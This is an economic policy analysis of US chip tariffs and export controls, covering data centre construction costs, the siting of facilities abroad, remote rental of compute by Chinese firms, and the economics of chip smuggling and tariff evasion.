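pass-through = 1 / (1 + Γ + Φ)

Φ (phi) measures how far the seller's cost of producing one more unit falls when it sells less. Γ (gamma) measures how far the seller cuts its markup when its price rises relative to competitors' prices. The buyer pays the whole tariff if both are zero and half of it if they add up to 1.

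Packaging and memory limit how many AI chips the industry can make, and a producer at its limit has a high Φ. Nvidia also has a lot of room to cut prices, since its gross margin was about 75% in its 2025 financial year. Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and enters the country at $30,000. With a 25% tariff and no price cut, the buyer pays $37,500. If Nvidia cuts the price to $27,000, the buyer pays $33,750, pass-through is 50%, and Nvidia's margin falls only from 75% to 72%.

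Whether Nvidia would do that depends on its other customers. If buyers in Europe, Asia and the Gulf will take the same chip at $30,000, Nvidia has no reason to sell it to an American for less. But American buyers account for so much of the demand that Nvidia probably could not sell all of its chips elsewhere at $30,000, which would push it towards some discount. When customers are queuing, however, some American buyers would pay $37,500 rather than lose their place. It therefore seems plausible that American buyers would pay anywhere between half and all of the tariff.

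Most AI chips also arrive inside servers. Server assemblers' margins are too thin to absorb a 25% duty, so any discount would have to come from the chip designer. If the designer is Nvidia, AMD or Google, an American company still bears the cost. Durante and York write that in trade generally, a "foreign exporter" is often the overseas arm of an American firm.

Past prices are little help here, because the product keeps changing. According to CCIA, the technology trade association, the number of digital processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell by another 24% and the total value more than doubled. CCIA describes this as servers becoming more expensive, but much of the rise must come from servers getting larger, since a rack of 72 AI chips can enter the country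 as one unit. The average value per unit is therefore a very poor measure of the price of the computing power inside.

### From a tariff to a data centre's bill

The effect on construction cost is a product of three numbers:

rise in data centre cost = tariff rate × share of cost covered × pass-through

CCIA's estimate fits this formula. The June version of its *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) assumes that computing equipment makes up 78% of data centre spending and that the United States imports 80% of that equipment, so the tariff applies to 62.4% of the cost. With full pass-through, a 25% tariff would raise data centre costs by 15.6%. CCIA's October update uses the same figure.

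Each input is debatable. CCIA's 80% is the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70–90%, but the covered share could be higher, since CCIA also notes that the United States imports more than 95% of its servers. The 78% may be too high. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* uses McKinsey figures that put servers, storage and networking at about 65% of the total, and Silverado's *Scaling Servers* cites a Bank of America analysis that puts servers alone at about two-thirds. The rate is also uncertain. According to American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff*, trade deals cap chip tariffs at 15% for the European Union, South Korea, Japan and Switzerland, and Taiwan has a quota.

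The table shows how much these choices matter. The 90% column uses a figure close to most of the 2025 estimates, and the 53% column uses Freund's estimate.

| Goods taxed | Rate | Share of cost covered | Rise at 100% pass-through | Rise at 90% | Rise at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers, CCIA's assumptions | 25% | 62% | 15.6% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Chips and servers, McKinsey's equipment share, 80% imported | 25% | 52% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
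| Chips and servers at the 15% cap | 15% | 62% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Chips only, 54% of cost, 60% imported | 25% | 32% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Metals and electrical equipment only | 25% | 12% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |

The fourth row combines two CSIS figures: chips account for 54 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre, and the United States imports about 60% of the chips it uses. CSIS gets a much larger increase, $1.4 trillion on a $2.7 trillion buildout from a 100% tariff, but only by taxing every chip, including the 40% it treats as domestic. Taxing only the imported 60% would add about $870 billion.

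The last row is closest to the present, with AI chips and servers exempt and most other inputs taxed. Buildings, power and cooling make up roughly 35% of the cost. Part of that goes on labour and domestic goods, so the estimate treats a third of it, or 12% of the total, as imported and taxed. The 25% rate is a rough average of the tariffs on metals, grid equipment and other goods. The estimate may be too high, because CSIS found that the list of metal products subject to tariffs leaves out large generators, switchgear and backup power systems, and that the tariffs mainly affect structural steel and cooling units. Higher prices from American producers would raise the estimate. If another 12% of the cost goes on domestic materials whose prices rise by half the tariff rate, the total increase is 4.5%.

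An earlier CSIS estimate is in the same range. *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimates that the tariffs then in force or proposed would add $75–100 billion to costs over five years, around 3% of the $3 trillion.

The building, power and cooling for a 100-megawatt data centre would cost about $1 billion, based on CSIS's figure of $10 million per megawatt for everything except computing equipment. If that is 35% of the total, the whole facility costs about $2.9 billion. Today's tariffs would add roughly $90 million, and CCIA's version of Phase 2 would add about $450 million.

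Phase 2 may be narrower than that, because Lutnick has described an exemption for companies that commit to US manufacturing. If suppliers of half the taxed hardware qualified, CCIA's 15.6% would fall to 7.8%. CSIS expects that exempting companies with an American presence would leave only a minimal cost, because Nvidia, TSMC and the big cloud companies have all committed to invest.

### Testing CCIA's $180 billion

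Beyond the 15.6% figure, CCIA estimated in October that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would put about $900 billion of planned 2027–31 data centre investment and 474,000 jobs at risk, and cost the country about $180 billion a year. Its June estimates were $450 billion, 243,000 jobs and $90 billion a year.

The $180 billion is investment that CCIA expects companies to cancel, delay or move abroad, not tax. That is why it is so much larger than the roughly $72 billion that a 25% duty would raise on a year of processing-unit imports at the 2026 pace. CCIA's own June estimate of the duty was about $70 billion a year, so the two sources agree on the tax but disagree on how companies would react to it.

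CCIA divides the industry into three groups and assumes a reaction for each:

| Investors | Share of buildout | Share of their plans affected | Share of total affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies that fund themselves | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Independent developers and AI cloud firms | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Smaller operators and others | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total is 20%, which CCIA applies to $2.25 trillion of spending to get $450 billion. A 20% drop after a 15.6% price rise implies a price elasticity of about 1.3, meaning that a 1% rise in cost cuts investment by 1.3%. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) takes the same 1.3 from a study by Cette and colleagues and applies it to computing and communications goods in general, so the overall figure is plausible. But the split between groups rests on judgement, and halving the three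 reactions, to 5%, 20% and 10%, would halve every figure that follows.

CCIA's estimate depends most on the 40% figure for independent developers. CCIA reasons that these developers borrow heavily and expect returns on equity of 11–19%, which a 15.6% rise in costs would largely wipe out. That holds if they can't raise their prices. But when computing power is scarce, a cost increase for all American providers at once should push up rental prices, so customers would pay part of it. CCIA's example is a 600-megawatt project in Abilene, Texas, cancelled in March 2026 under financing strain. The cancellation came before any wider chip tariff, so it shows that these companies are fragile but not how they respond to a tariff.

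CCIA also cites Bloomberg's report that almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delays because of supply shortages. This weakens its case, because if the supply of chips, transformers and grid connections limits the buildout, a cancelled project frees them for other projects, and total construction falls by less than the sum of the cancellations.

CCIA counts an investment that slips from 2031 to 2032 as "at risk", the same as one that moves abroad or never happens, and gives no breakdown. Projects that move abroad are lost to the American construction industry, but American AI companies could still use them.

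The estimate rose from June to October because CCIA moved the window forward a year and used a larger forecast of spending, not because of tariffs. If CCIA still assumes that 20% of plans are affected, $900 billion implies a buildout of $4.5 trillion, twice the June figure. The estimate will keep growing as long as the spending forecasts do.

CCIA converts lost investment to lost GDP by counting 65 cents of each dollar as American value added, then multiplying by 1.7 for knock-on spending. That gives $1.10, which it rounds to a dollar. The 65 cents includes the profits that American designers earn on chips made abroad. Those profits disappear only if the chips go unsold, which is unlikely during a shortage. Excluding them leaves about 38 cents, because CCIA assumes that 62% of the cost is imported, and the annual loss falls from $180 billion to about $116 billion. CCIA derives its jobs figure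 from the GDP loss, so it is not separate evidence. The conversion uses Okun's law, a rule of thumb from past recessions in which a 1% fall in output raises unemployment by half a percentage point. Builders and electricians who lose one project in a busy market often find another.

CCIA has a lot to gain from lower tariffs because its members include Amazon, Google and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of the taxed hardware. On the implied $4.5 trillion, the duty would come to about $140 billion a year before any cancellations. CCIA wants the government to keep the data centre exemption, drop its 100-megawatt minimum and extend it to the proposed tariffs on excess capacity. Removing the minimum would also help smaller companies, which CCIA expects to be hit hardest. CCIA funded CSIS's brief on chip tariffs, so the brief is not a fully independent check.

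Other estimates measure different things. The American Action Forum put the cost of a plain 25% tariff on chip imports at nearly $31 billion a year after offsets, and at about $6.5 billion with a medium level of exemptions. The estimate covers about $241 billion of chips and components, so it leaves out most servers. ITIF projects that a 25% chip tariff would reduce GDP by a total of $1.6 trillion over ten years. That averages $160 billion a year, which is close to CCIA's number but covers the whole economy.

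These estimates focus on losses and leave out tariff revenue, which companies pay but the country keeps. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal find that the 2025 tariffs had a small net effect on American welfare, because gains in income and revenue roughly offset large losses to consumers. That effect could be positive or negative depending on whether foreign exporters cut their prices, and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal call the data on that inconclusive.

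### What dearer compute would mean for governance

Tariffs at today's rates raise costs by 3–5%, which is probably too little to change who builds frontier AI compute or how much gets built. A tariff on chips and servers would matter more, and it would help governance in some ways and hinder it in others.

Tariffs would favour the largest companies. By CCIA's figures, independent developers would shelve four times as large a share of their plans as the largest cloud companies would. Regulators would then have fewer companies to monitor, which would make their job easier. But a few firms would also control more of the computing power, one of the dangers that Sastry and colleagues warn about. University researchers and small safety organisations, which mostly rent their computing power, would pay more for it or use less.

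Some people would welcome the slowdown because they worry that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A tariff would cause a shorter delay. Suppose a developer's stock of computing power doubles every year. If its hardware costs 15.6% more and its budget stays the same, it gets 13.5% less computing power and falls about two and a half months behind. If CCIA is right that a fifth of the buildout would not go ahead on schedule, the delay is about four months. In both cases the delay happens once, and growth then continues at the old pace.

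A tariff is also a crude way to slow the most dangerous work. It raises the cost of a hospital's servers, a safety researcher's experiments and a frontier training run by the same percentage. The companies running the biggest training projects have the most money and are the least likely to cut back. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that tariff rates across countries followed trade deficits and, apart from the targeting of China, showed no link to strategic goals. A policy designed to slow AI through its hardware would instead apply only to very large clusters, wherever the chips were made, for example through a tax or licence.

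The delay would also fall mainly on the United States. Data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf don't pay American import duties, and neither do Chinese developers on the chips they buy at home. Tariffs would therefore not produce the worldwide AI slowdown that some people want, and they would give companies that can build abroad a new reason to do so.

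## Where data centres are built and who can rent them

US tariffs give companies a reason to build data centres abroad because they apply only to hardware that enters the country. Suppose a GB300 rack costs $4 million and Phase 2 has put the 25% chip tariff on it with no exemption. A company that imports the rack to Texas pays $1 million in duty. If the company ships the same rack from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi or to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, it owes no American duty. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) don't charge import duty on it either, since both have joined a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that sets the duty on computers at zero.

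A customer in California can then rent the rack over the internet. The customer's data goes out and the model's answers come back, but no goods cross the border for customs to value. The American tariff schedule also exempts telecommunications transmissions. Tariffs therefore apply to imported hardware but not to computing rented from abroad.

A WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions used to support this arrangement. Members agreed to it in 1998 and kept renewing it until a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, which closed on 30 March 2026. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) gives a gloomy account of the meeting. The moratorium was still "currently lapsed" in the autumn, when the WTO's General Council met for two days without deciding anything, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A group of 67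 members has its own deal on electronic commerce. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning that deal's status at the WTO, while China and Singapore defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

The lapse probably matters little for AI. It allows governments to tax incoming data but doesn't make doing so easier. Customs duties are usually a percentage of declared value, and a file of model weights that one company sends between its own offices has no price. A government that wanted to tax imported computing would find it simpler to tax the rental payments.

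### What a tariff would have to outweigh

A company choosing between Texas and Johor also compares power, permits, distance from customers and the cost of borrowing. These factors can be roughly compared with a tariff. CCIA's version of Phase 2 would add about $450 million to the cost of the 100-megawatt data centre, which would otherwise be about $2.9 billion. That is about $18 million for each percentage point of tariff.

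Delay is expensive by comparison. A site of that size would hold about 40,000 B300s, at roughly 2.5 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*), so a fully rented site would bring in about $210 million a month. Half that is more realistic, because large customers on long contracts pay less and some chips sit idle. Subtracting about $40 million for a month's electricity and the hardware's loss of value leaves roughly $65 million forgone for each month of delay.

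| Advantage of the American site | Value | Tariff rate that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity one cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper, for five years | $44 million | 2.4% |
| Borrowing one percentage point cheaper, for five years | $87 million | 4.8% |
| Opening one month sooner | $65 million | 3.6% |

An American site that opened three months sooner, borrowed one percentage point more cheaply and paid two cents less for power would stay ahead of a Malaysian site until the tariff reached about 20%. But if Johor could supply power six months before Texas, the Malaysian site would be ahead by about $390 million even without a tariff.

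Power supply and permits therefore matter mostly because they affect how long a data centre takes to build. Supply shortages are delaying many American projects, while developers in China can build 100 megawatts in 12 months, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Distance matters much less. Training can run anywhere, and a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from the American east coast to Singapore and back, much less time than a large model takes to answer a hard question.

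Financing generally favours the United States. American cloud companies pay for data centres from cash flow, bonds and private credit. Self-built sites make up 48% of American capacity, compared with 16% in ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Landlords own the rest, which they finance mostly with bank loans (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*).

There is little evidence that tariffs have moved any data centre project so far. CCIA has reason to publicise such a case, but the Abilene project it cites was cancelled rather than moved. Technology companies have pledged billions of dollars to Southeast Asia, which *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes to land, electricity and growing digital markets. Today's tariffs add only about $90 million to the cost of a 100-megawatt site, as much as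 a six-week delay would, so they are unlikely to decide where anyone builds. This evidence is a poor guide to the effect of a 25% tariff on all AI servers, which companies have never had to pay.

### Renting before November 2026

Until November 2026, American export controls also did not cover most rented computing. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export meant shipping hardware or handing over software, and a remote customer received neither.

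Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries, even subsidiaries in other countries. BIS restated this in May 2026, after questions about whether Chinese companies had bought chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). An exporter could therefore need a licence to sell a B300 to a Chinese company in Kuala Lumpur, while the same company could rent that chip there by the hour without one.

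Chinese companies made heavy use of chips rented abroad. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached advanced chips through foreign cloud companies. It also counts about 3 gigawatts of data centres under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, by August 2026 BIS enforcement staff were listing the countries where Chinese firms rented chips and, separately, countries with black markets.

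### The licence for serving Chinese customers

The November 2026 chip rule largely closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on 16 November, shortly before a summit in Shenzhen, and it took effect three days later. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the seller knows that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bureau reviews applications case by case.

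"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the measure of chip speed in the January 2026 tariff. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips of early 2025, so about 760 of those chips would reach the threshold. The newer Nvidia B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, based on Nvidia's published speeds, so about 200 of them, or three GB300 racks, would reach it. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to catch almost any AI data centre.

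A customer just under the limit could not train a frontier model from scratch. Running 760 of the older chips for three months at typical efficiency gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That much compute is enough to adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

Splitting the work between neighbouring buildings does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network as a single whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Under the BIS definition, a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of twenty unconnected sites. Those chips could answer users' questions, because each question is a small job, but a large training run needs fast connections between all its chips.

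The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume to Chinese companies. The owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips must then get a licence. Data centres, foundries and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A covered American chip remains covered inside a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

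Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat of restrictions gives the US power over foreign sites because BIS can't easily switch off chips already in a building in Johor, but it can stop the owner from getting more. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past rentals contestable, so operators may dispute whether they broke the law.

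An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see on social media and shopping sites. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It may also be hard to enforce, since the same chips can train a language model, and a data centre operator may not be able to tell which job a customer is running.

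### The licence for five countries

The second provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS says the risk of chips being diverted to unlicensed users is higher than normal in these countries.

Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt if reports are filed, but accounts differ on who must file them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file monthly reports, while Morrison Foerster writes that the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. Either way, BIS gets a record of chips that reach American-owned sites in the five countries.

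The exemption favours American cloud companies. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers needs a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, while an American competitor operating in Malaysia doesn't. Singapore's government is asking Washington about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

BIS also tightened its checks on foundries and formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced. It has warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

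### How much computing is at stake

Garcia Herrero quotes estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up about 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, so the region would supply about 15% of all Chinese computing power. China would find it hard to replace this rented capacity at home. According to Garcia Herrero, two leading Chinese AI chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55–75% below Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022.

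The 23% is the most that the rule could remove in 2026, and the actual loss should be smaller because BIS may grant some licences, the recommender exception will cover some of the use, and some customers will stay under the threshold. Renting abroad was also never as good as owning chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* lists limited allocations, queues, slow cross-border connections and little freedom to customise the hardware. Still, Chinese companies had few other lawful ways to use the newest chips in large numbers.

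Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. These figures include all data centres, so they don't measure how many AI chips Chinese companies rent. Two operators with ties to China, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest operators. Both lose out because their main tenants now need licences and the exemption for American companies doesn't cover Bridge or DayOne.

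Within days, Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply, and Nvidia told local partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Data centres in Asia began offering capacity meant for Chinese customers to buyers in the United States and western Europe. Rental prices for the B300 fell by 7% in under a month, to $7.72 an hour, but were still 58% higher than a year earlier. Stan takes these prices from Liquid Compute, a startup that is building an exchange for computing capacity and so would benefit from an active market. Supply does not look plentiful overall, since new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive.

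Those offers are the clearest case so far of untaxed computing coming into the United States over the internet. An export control, not a tariff, prompted them.

### Control by place and control by licence

If a tariff did push data centres abroad, it would change how the American government could control them. In the United States, officials can inspect a data centre, demand its records, ask a court to shut it down and apply any law that Congress passes later. They can do little of that in Johor without Malaysia's help. Instead, they rely on licence conditions, which BIS sets before the chips leave, and on the threat of withholding the next shipment. That threat is strong while owners need new chips every year or two, but weaker against an owner who already has enough.

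The loss is smaller when the data centre's owner is American, because a court in California can order an American cloud company to hand over records from its site in Johor. It is much harder for the court to compel a Malaysian or Emirati owner to do the same.

A good argument on the other side is that jurisdiction is worth little without a rule to enforce. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that American rules didn't stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips inside the United States. The November rule seems to leave this unchanged, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a cloud company that buys chips for a site in Ohio is doing none of these. On that reading, renting 1,000 H200s to ByteDance would need a licence if the chips were in Johor but not if they were in Ohio, so a tariff that moved them to Johor would bring them under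 a stricter rule.

On balance, it still seems better for compute governance to have the chips in Ohio than in Malaysia. Congress could close the domestic gap with one law, but tighter control over sites in Malaysia depends on cooperation from the government there or on threats. The chips' location also affects more than Chinese access. If the United States later wanted safety tests or incident reports for frontier training runs, it could require them at home but would have to write them into licences abroad.

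Even a modest shift of data centre capacity from the United States to Asian countries other than China would add a lot to BIS's work. Everlyn and colleagues estimate end-2026 capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific. If 5% of the American total had been built in Asian countries other than China instead, capacity there would be almost a fifth larger.

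### Who pays a duty and who needs a licence

Tariffs and licences fall on different buyers. The table shows how they apply today to a server with H200 chips. The UAE is in a group of countries that already needed licences, and the exemption for American companies in the five newly listed countries does not cover it. Every foreign site also needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

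| Buyer and site | US duty | US licence to buy |
|---|---|---|
| American company, new 150-megawatt AI site in Texas | None | None |
| American company, 20-megawatt site in Texas | 25%, unless another exemption applies | None |
| American company, site in Johor | None | None, with reporting |
| Malaysian company, site in Johor | None | Required |
| Any company, site in Abu Dhabi | None | Required |

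The 100-megawatt minimum in the data centre exemption favours large sites, which may help regulators. A company that needs that much power has to negotiate with a utility and apply for permits, and its building is visible in satellite images. If the duty pushes smaller operators' customers towards the large cloud providers, more of the country's AI computing will run at sites officials already know about.

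But 100 megawatts is very large for this purpose. A site that size could run about 70,000 H200s, roughly 90 times the number at which BIS starts to worry about a Chinese customer abroad. A 20-megawatt site could hold 14,000 H200s, enough for serious training, but its owner has to pay the duty. The owner could build in Johor instead, or its customers could rent from an Asian provider with spare capacity. Either would move the computing further from American regulators. Most customers would probably find the big American clouds easier, since the hardware is untaxed and there is no licence to wait for. The exemption therefore seems more likely to concentrate computing in the United States than to scatter it.

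The effect is slight for now because the duty applies to so few chips. It would be much larger if Phase 2 taxed newer chips and kept the exemption. If Phase 2 taxed them without the exemption, the big cloud companies would pay the full duty in Texas, while in Johor they would pay no duty and need no purchase licence.

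## Smuggling and rerouted trade

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a user or country for which BIS has given no licence. For example, a server shipped to Johor owes no US duty, and its owner may be tempted to send it on to Shenzhen. Tariffs could encourage diversion by making it more profitable, or by increasing the wider trade in misdeclared goods, which chip smugglers can use. They could also discourage it by making chips more expensive or by bringing in more inspectors.

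### When diversion pays

The expected profit on a smuggled server is roughly:

profit = resale price in China − purchase price − transport and middlemen − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

The resale price has changed the most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put it at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. In June 2026, TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that the price of a B300 server in China had more than doubled in six months, from 4 million yuan (just under $600,000). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that by late November sellers in China were openly asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, which implies that the server sells for about $600,000 in the US.

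The expected penalty is harder to estimate. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, which would be $1.2 million here. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators detect about 25% of diversion, with a range of 10% to 80%. The table uses 25% as the chance of a fine, which is a high estimate because many detected cases never end in one. The table also assumes that transport and middlemen cost 10% of the purchase price.

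| One B300 server | At 1.75 times the US price, as in 2025 | At 5.5 times the US price, as in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resale price in China | $1,050,000 | $3,300,000 |
| Purchase price | −$600,000 | −$600,000 |
| Transport and middlemen | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Expected fine | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Profit without a US duty | $90,000 | $2,340,000 |
| Profit with a 25% US duty | −$60,000 | $2,190,000 |

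At the 2025 markup, a 25% duty would have turned a small profit into a loss. At the November markup, the same duty cuts the profit by about 6%, and it would have to reach 390% to eliminate the profit. The November price is close to the highest that sellers were asking, so real deals are probably less profitable. But at half that price, the smuggler would still make $690,000 without the duty and $540,000 with it.

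Fines have a similar problem. At the November markup, a smuggler certain to pay the full $1.2 million fine would still make more than $1.4 million per server. Prison and the difficulty of getting the chips are stronger deterrents.

### Which duties enter the sum

The duty in the table is hypothetical because the chip tariff does not cover the B300. If it did, smugglers would have a reason to buy abroad, where they would avoid the duty and where American investigators have less power.

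Under the ordinary drawback rules, a smuggler whose export papers named a lawful destination might have recovered most of the duty. The chip tariff allows no such refunds, so an H200 diverted from the United States is subject to the full 25% duty unless the importer falsely claimed an exempt use, such as an American data centre. The false claim would be customs fraud, in addition to the export offence.

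Chinese taxes add little to the gain from smuggling. China charges no basic duty on computers. Its retaliatory tariffs apply to American goods, and the dies in these chips mostly come from Taiwan. A smuggler who doesn't declare a $600,000 server avoids $78,000 in value-added tax, at a rate of 13%, but a business buyer could usually have reclaimed that.

Chinese customs checks probably matter more. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American rules, after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) linked the price rises of June 2026 to a customs freeze as well as the smuggling crackdown. Servers with the five-year-old A100 chip tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If customs holds up lawful chips, some buyers will turn to dealers who import chips without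 declaring them. Those dealers run little legal risk in reselling them, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China.

### Evidence that tariffs breed evasion

Economists can detect some smuggling of ordinary goods because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) compared what Hong Kong reported sending to China in 1998 with what China reported receiving from Hong Kong, for about 1,660 products. Without evasion or errors, the two figures should match. They found that the gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax.

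Importers cheated mostly by declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with a lower tax. In 1996, Chinese tax rates on closely related types of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap in the records was 64% larger for the highest-taxed types than for the lowest-taxed. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the 64% difference fell to about 3%.

NBER's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* found that evasion rose steeply only when the tax was above the median of 34%. One standard model predicts that higher taxes reduce evasion if the fine is proportional to the unpaid tax, because raising the tax also raises the fine.

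China reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States in 2025 than American customs recorded as arriving, a record gap that suggests as much as a quarter of Chinese shipments avoided tariffs, according to Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026). Before the first Trump tariffs, American customs recorded more than China reported, but this reversed around 2020, according to The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump’s Tariffs Last Year*. Federal Reserve research cited by ThePrint attributed nearly two-thirds of the gaps in Trump's first term to evasion. The same share of the 2025 gap would be about $75 billion.

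### Real relocation and relabelled goods

The gap mostly excludes goods sent through a third country, a practice called transshipment, because China usually records them as exports to that country. Transshipment can be lawful, but exporters can also use it to hide where goods come from.

Much of the shift in American trade since 2018 is genuine. Alfaro and Chor's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (NBER, 2026) covers more than 5,300 product categories and finds that China's share of American imports fell from about 21% in 2017 to 9% in the first eight months of 2025. An average additional tariff of 20 percentage points cut China's share of a product's imports by about 5 points. Vietnam and Mexico each gained more than 3 points of American imports. Taiwan also gained, overwhelmingly in computers and semiconductors. The AI boom must explain much of that gain, which is therefore weak evidence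 of tariff avoidance.

Firms also reacted faster in 2025 than in 2018. Alfaro and Chor's *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* finds, in early 2025 data, that trade was moving towards countries with lower additional tariffs and nearby supply networks.

In *Exports in Disguise?*, Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues used records of individual shipments to separate relocated production from relabelled goods in Vietnam. They counted a flow as rerouted if the same detailed product entered a Vietnamese province from China and left that province for the United States in the same quarter. A product that enters one province and leaves from another is more likely to have been used or processed on the way. A stricter version counted only goods imported and exported by the same firm, and a looser one matched flows across the whole country.

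They then compared Chinese products with the same products from countries that the tariffs didn't target, before and after each tariff. The average tariff increase, 12.5 percentage points, raised the rerouted share of Vietnam's exports to the United States by 1.74 points. The effect built up over several quarters and was still strong three years later. If the 2025 tariffs work the same way, much of the rerouting they cause has yet to appear.

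Vietnamese exports to the United States grew by $52.8 billion between 2018 and 2021. Iyoha and colleagues attribute 8.8% of that growth, about $4.7 billion, to rerouting, measured by province, and 39.8% to value added in Vietnam. Their whole-country measure puts rerouting at 21.1%. The province measure can miss rerouted goods that cross a provincial border, or wrongly count goods when a province happens to import and export the same product, but it seems the most reasonable of their three measures.

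This is a good reason to be careful with the larger numbers in circulation. The administration's case rests on White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), which concedes that differences between tariffs "create opportunities for arbitrage and evasion". Estimates of the trade involved vary enormously:

- Eskenazi and Levinson, in *White House Targets Tariff-Dodging Transshipment With Heightened Enforcement*, take a minimum of $34.2 billion a year from the White House report.
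- Exiger, a supply chain analysis firm, gave a mid-range estimate of $75 billion for the year to February 2026, with $19–34 billion in lost revenue, according to Fortune (2026).
- Buckton (2026), in *China’s $303bn ‘shadow trade’ exposed as apparent Asia-wide tariff dodge network*, used $303 billion as the headline figure.

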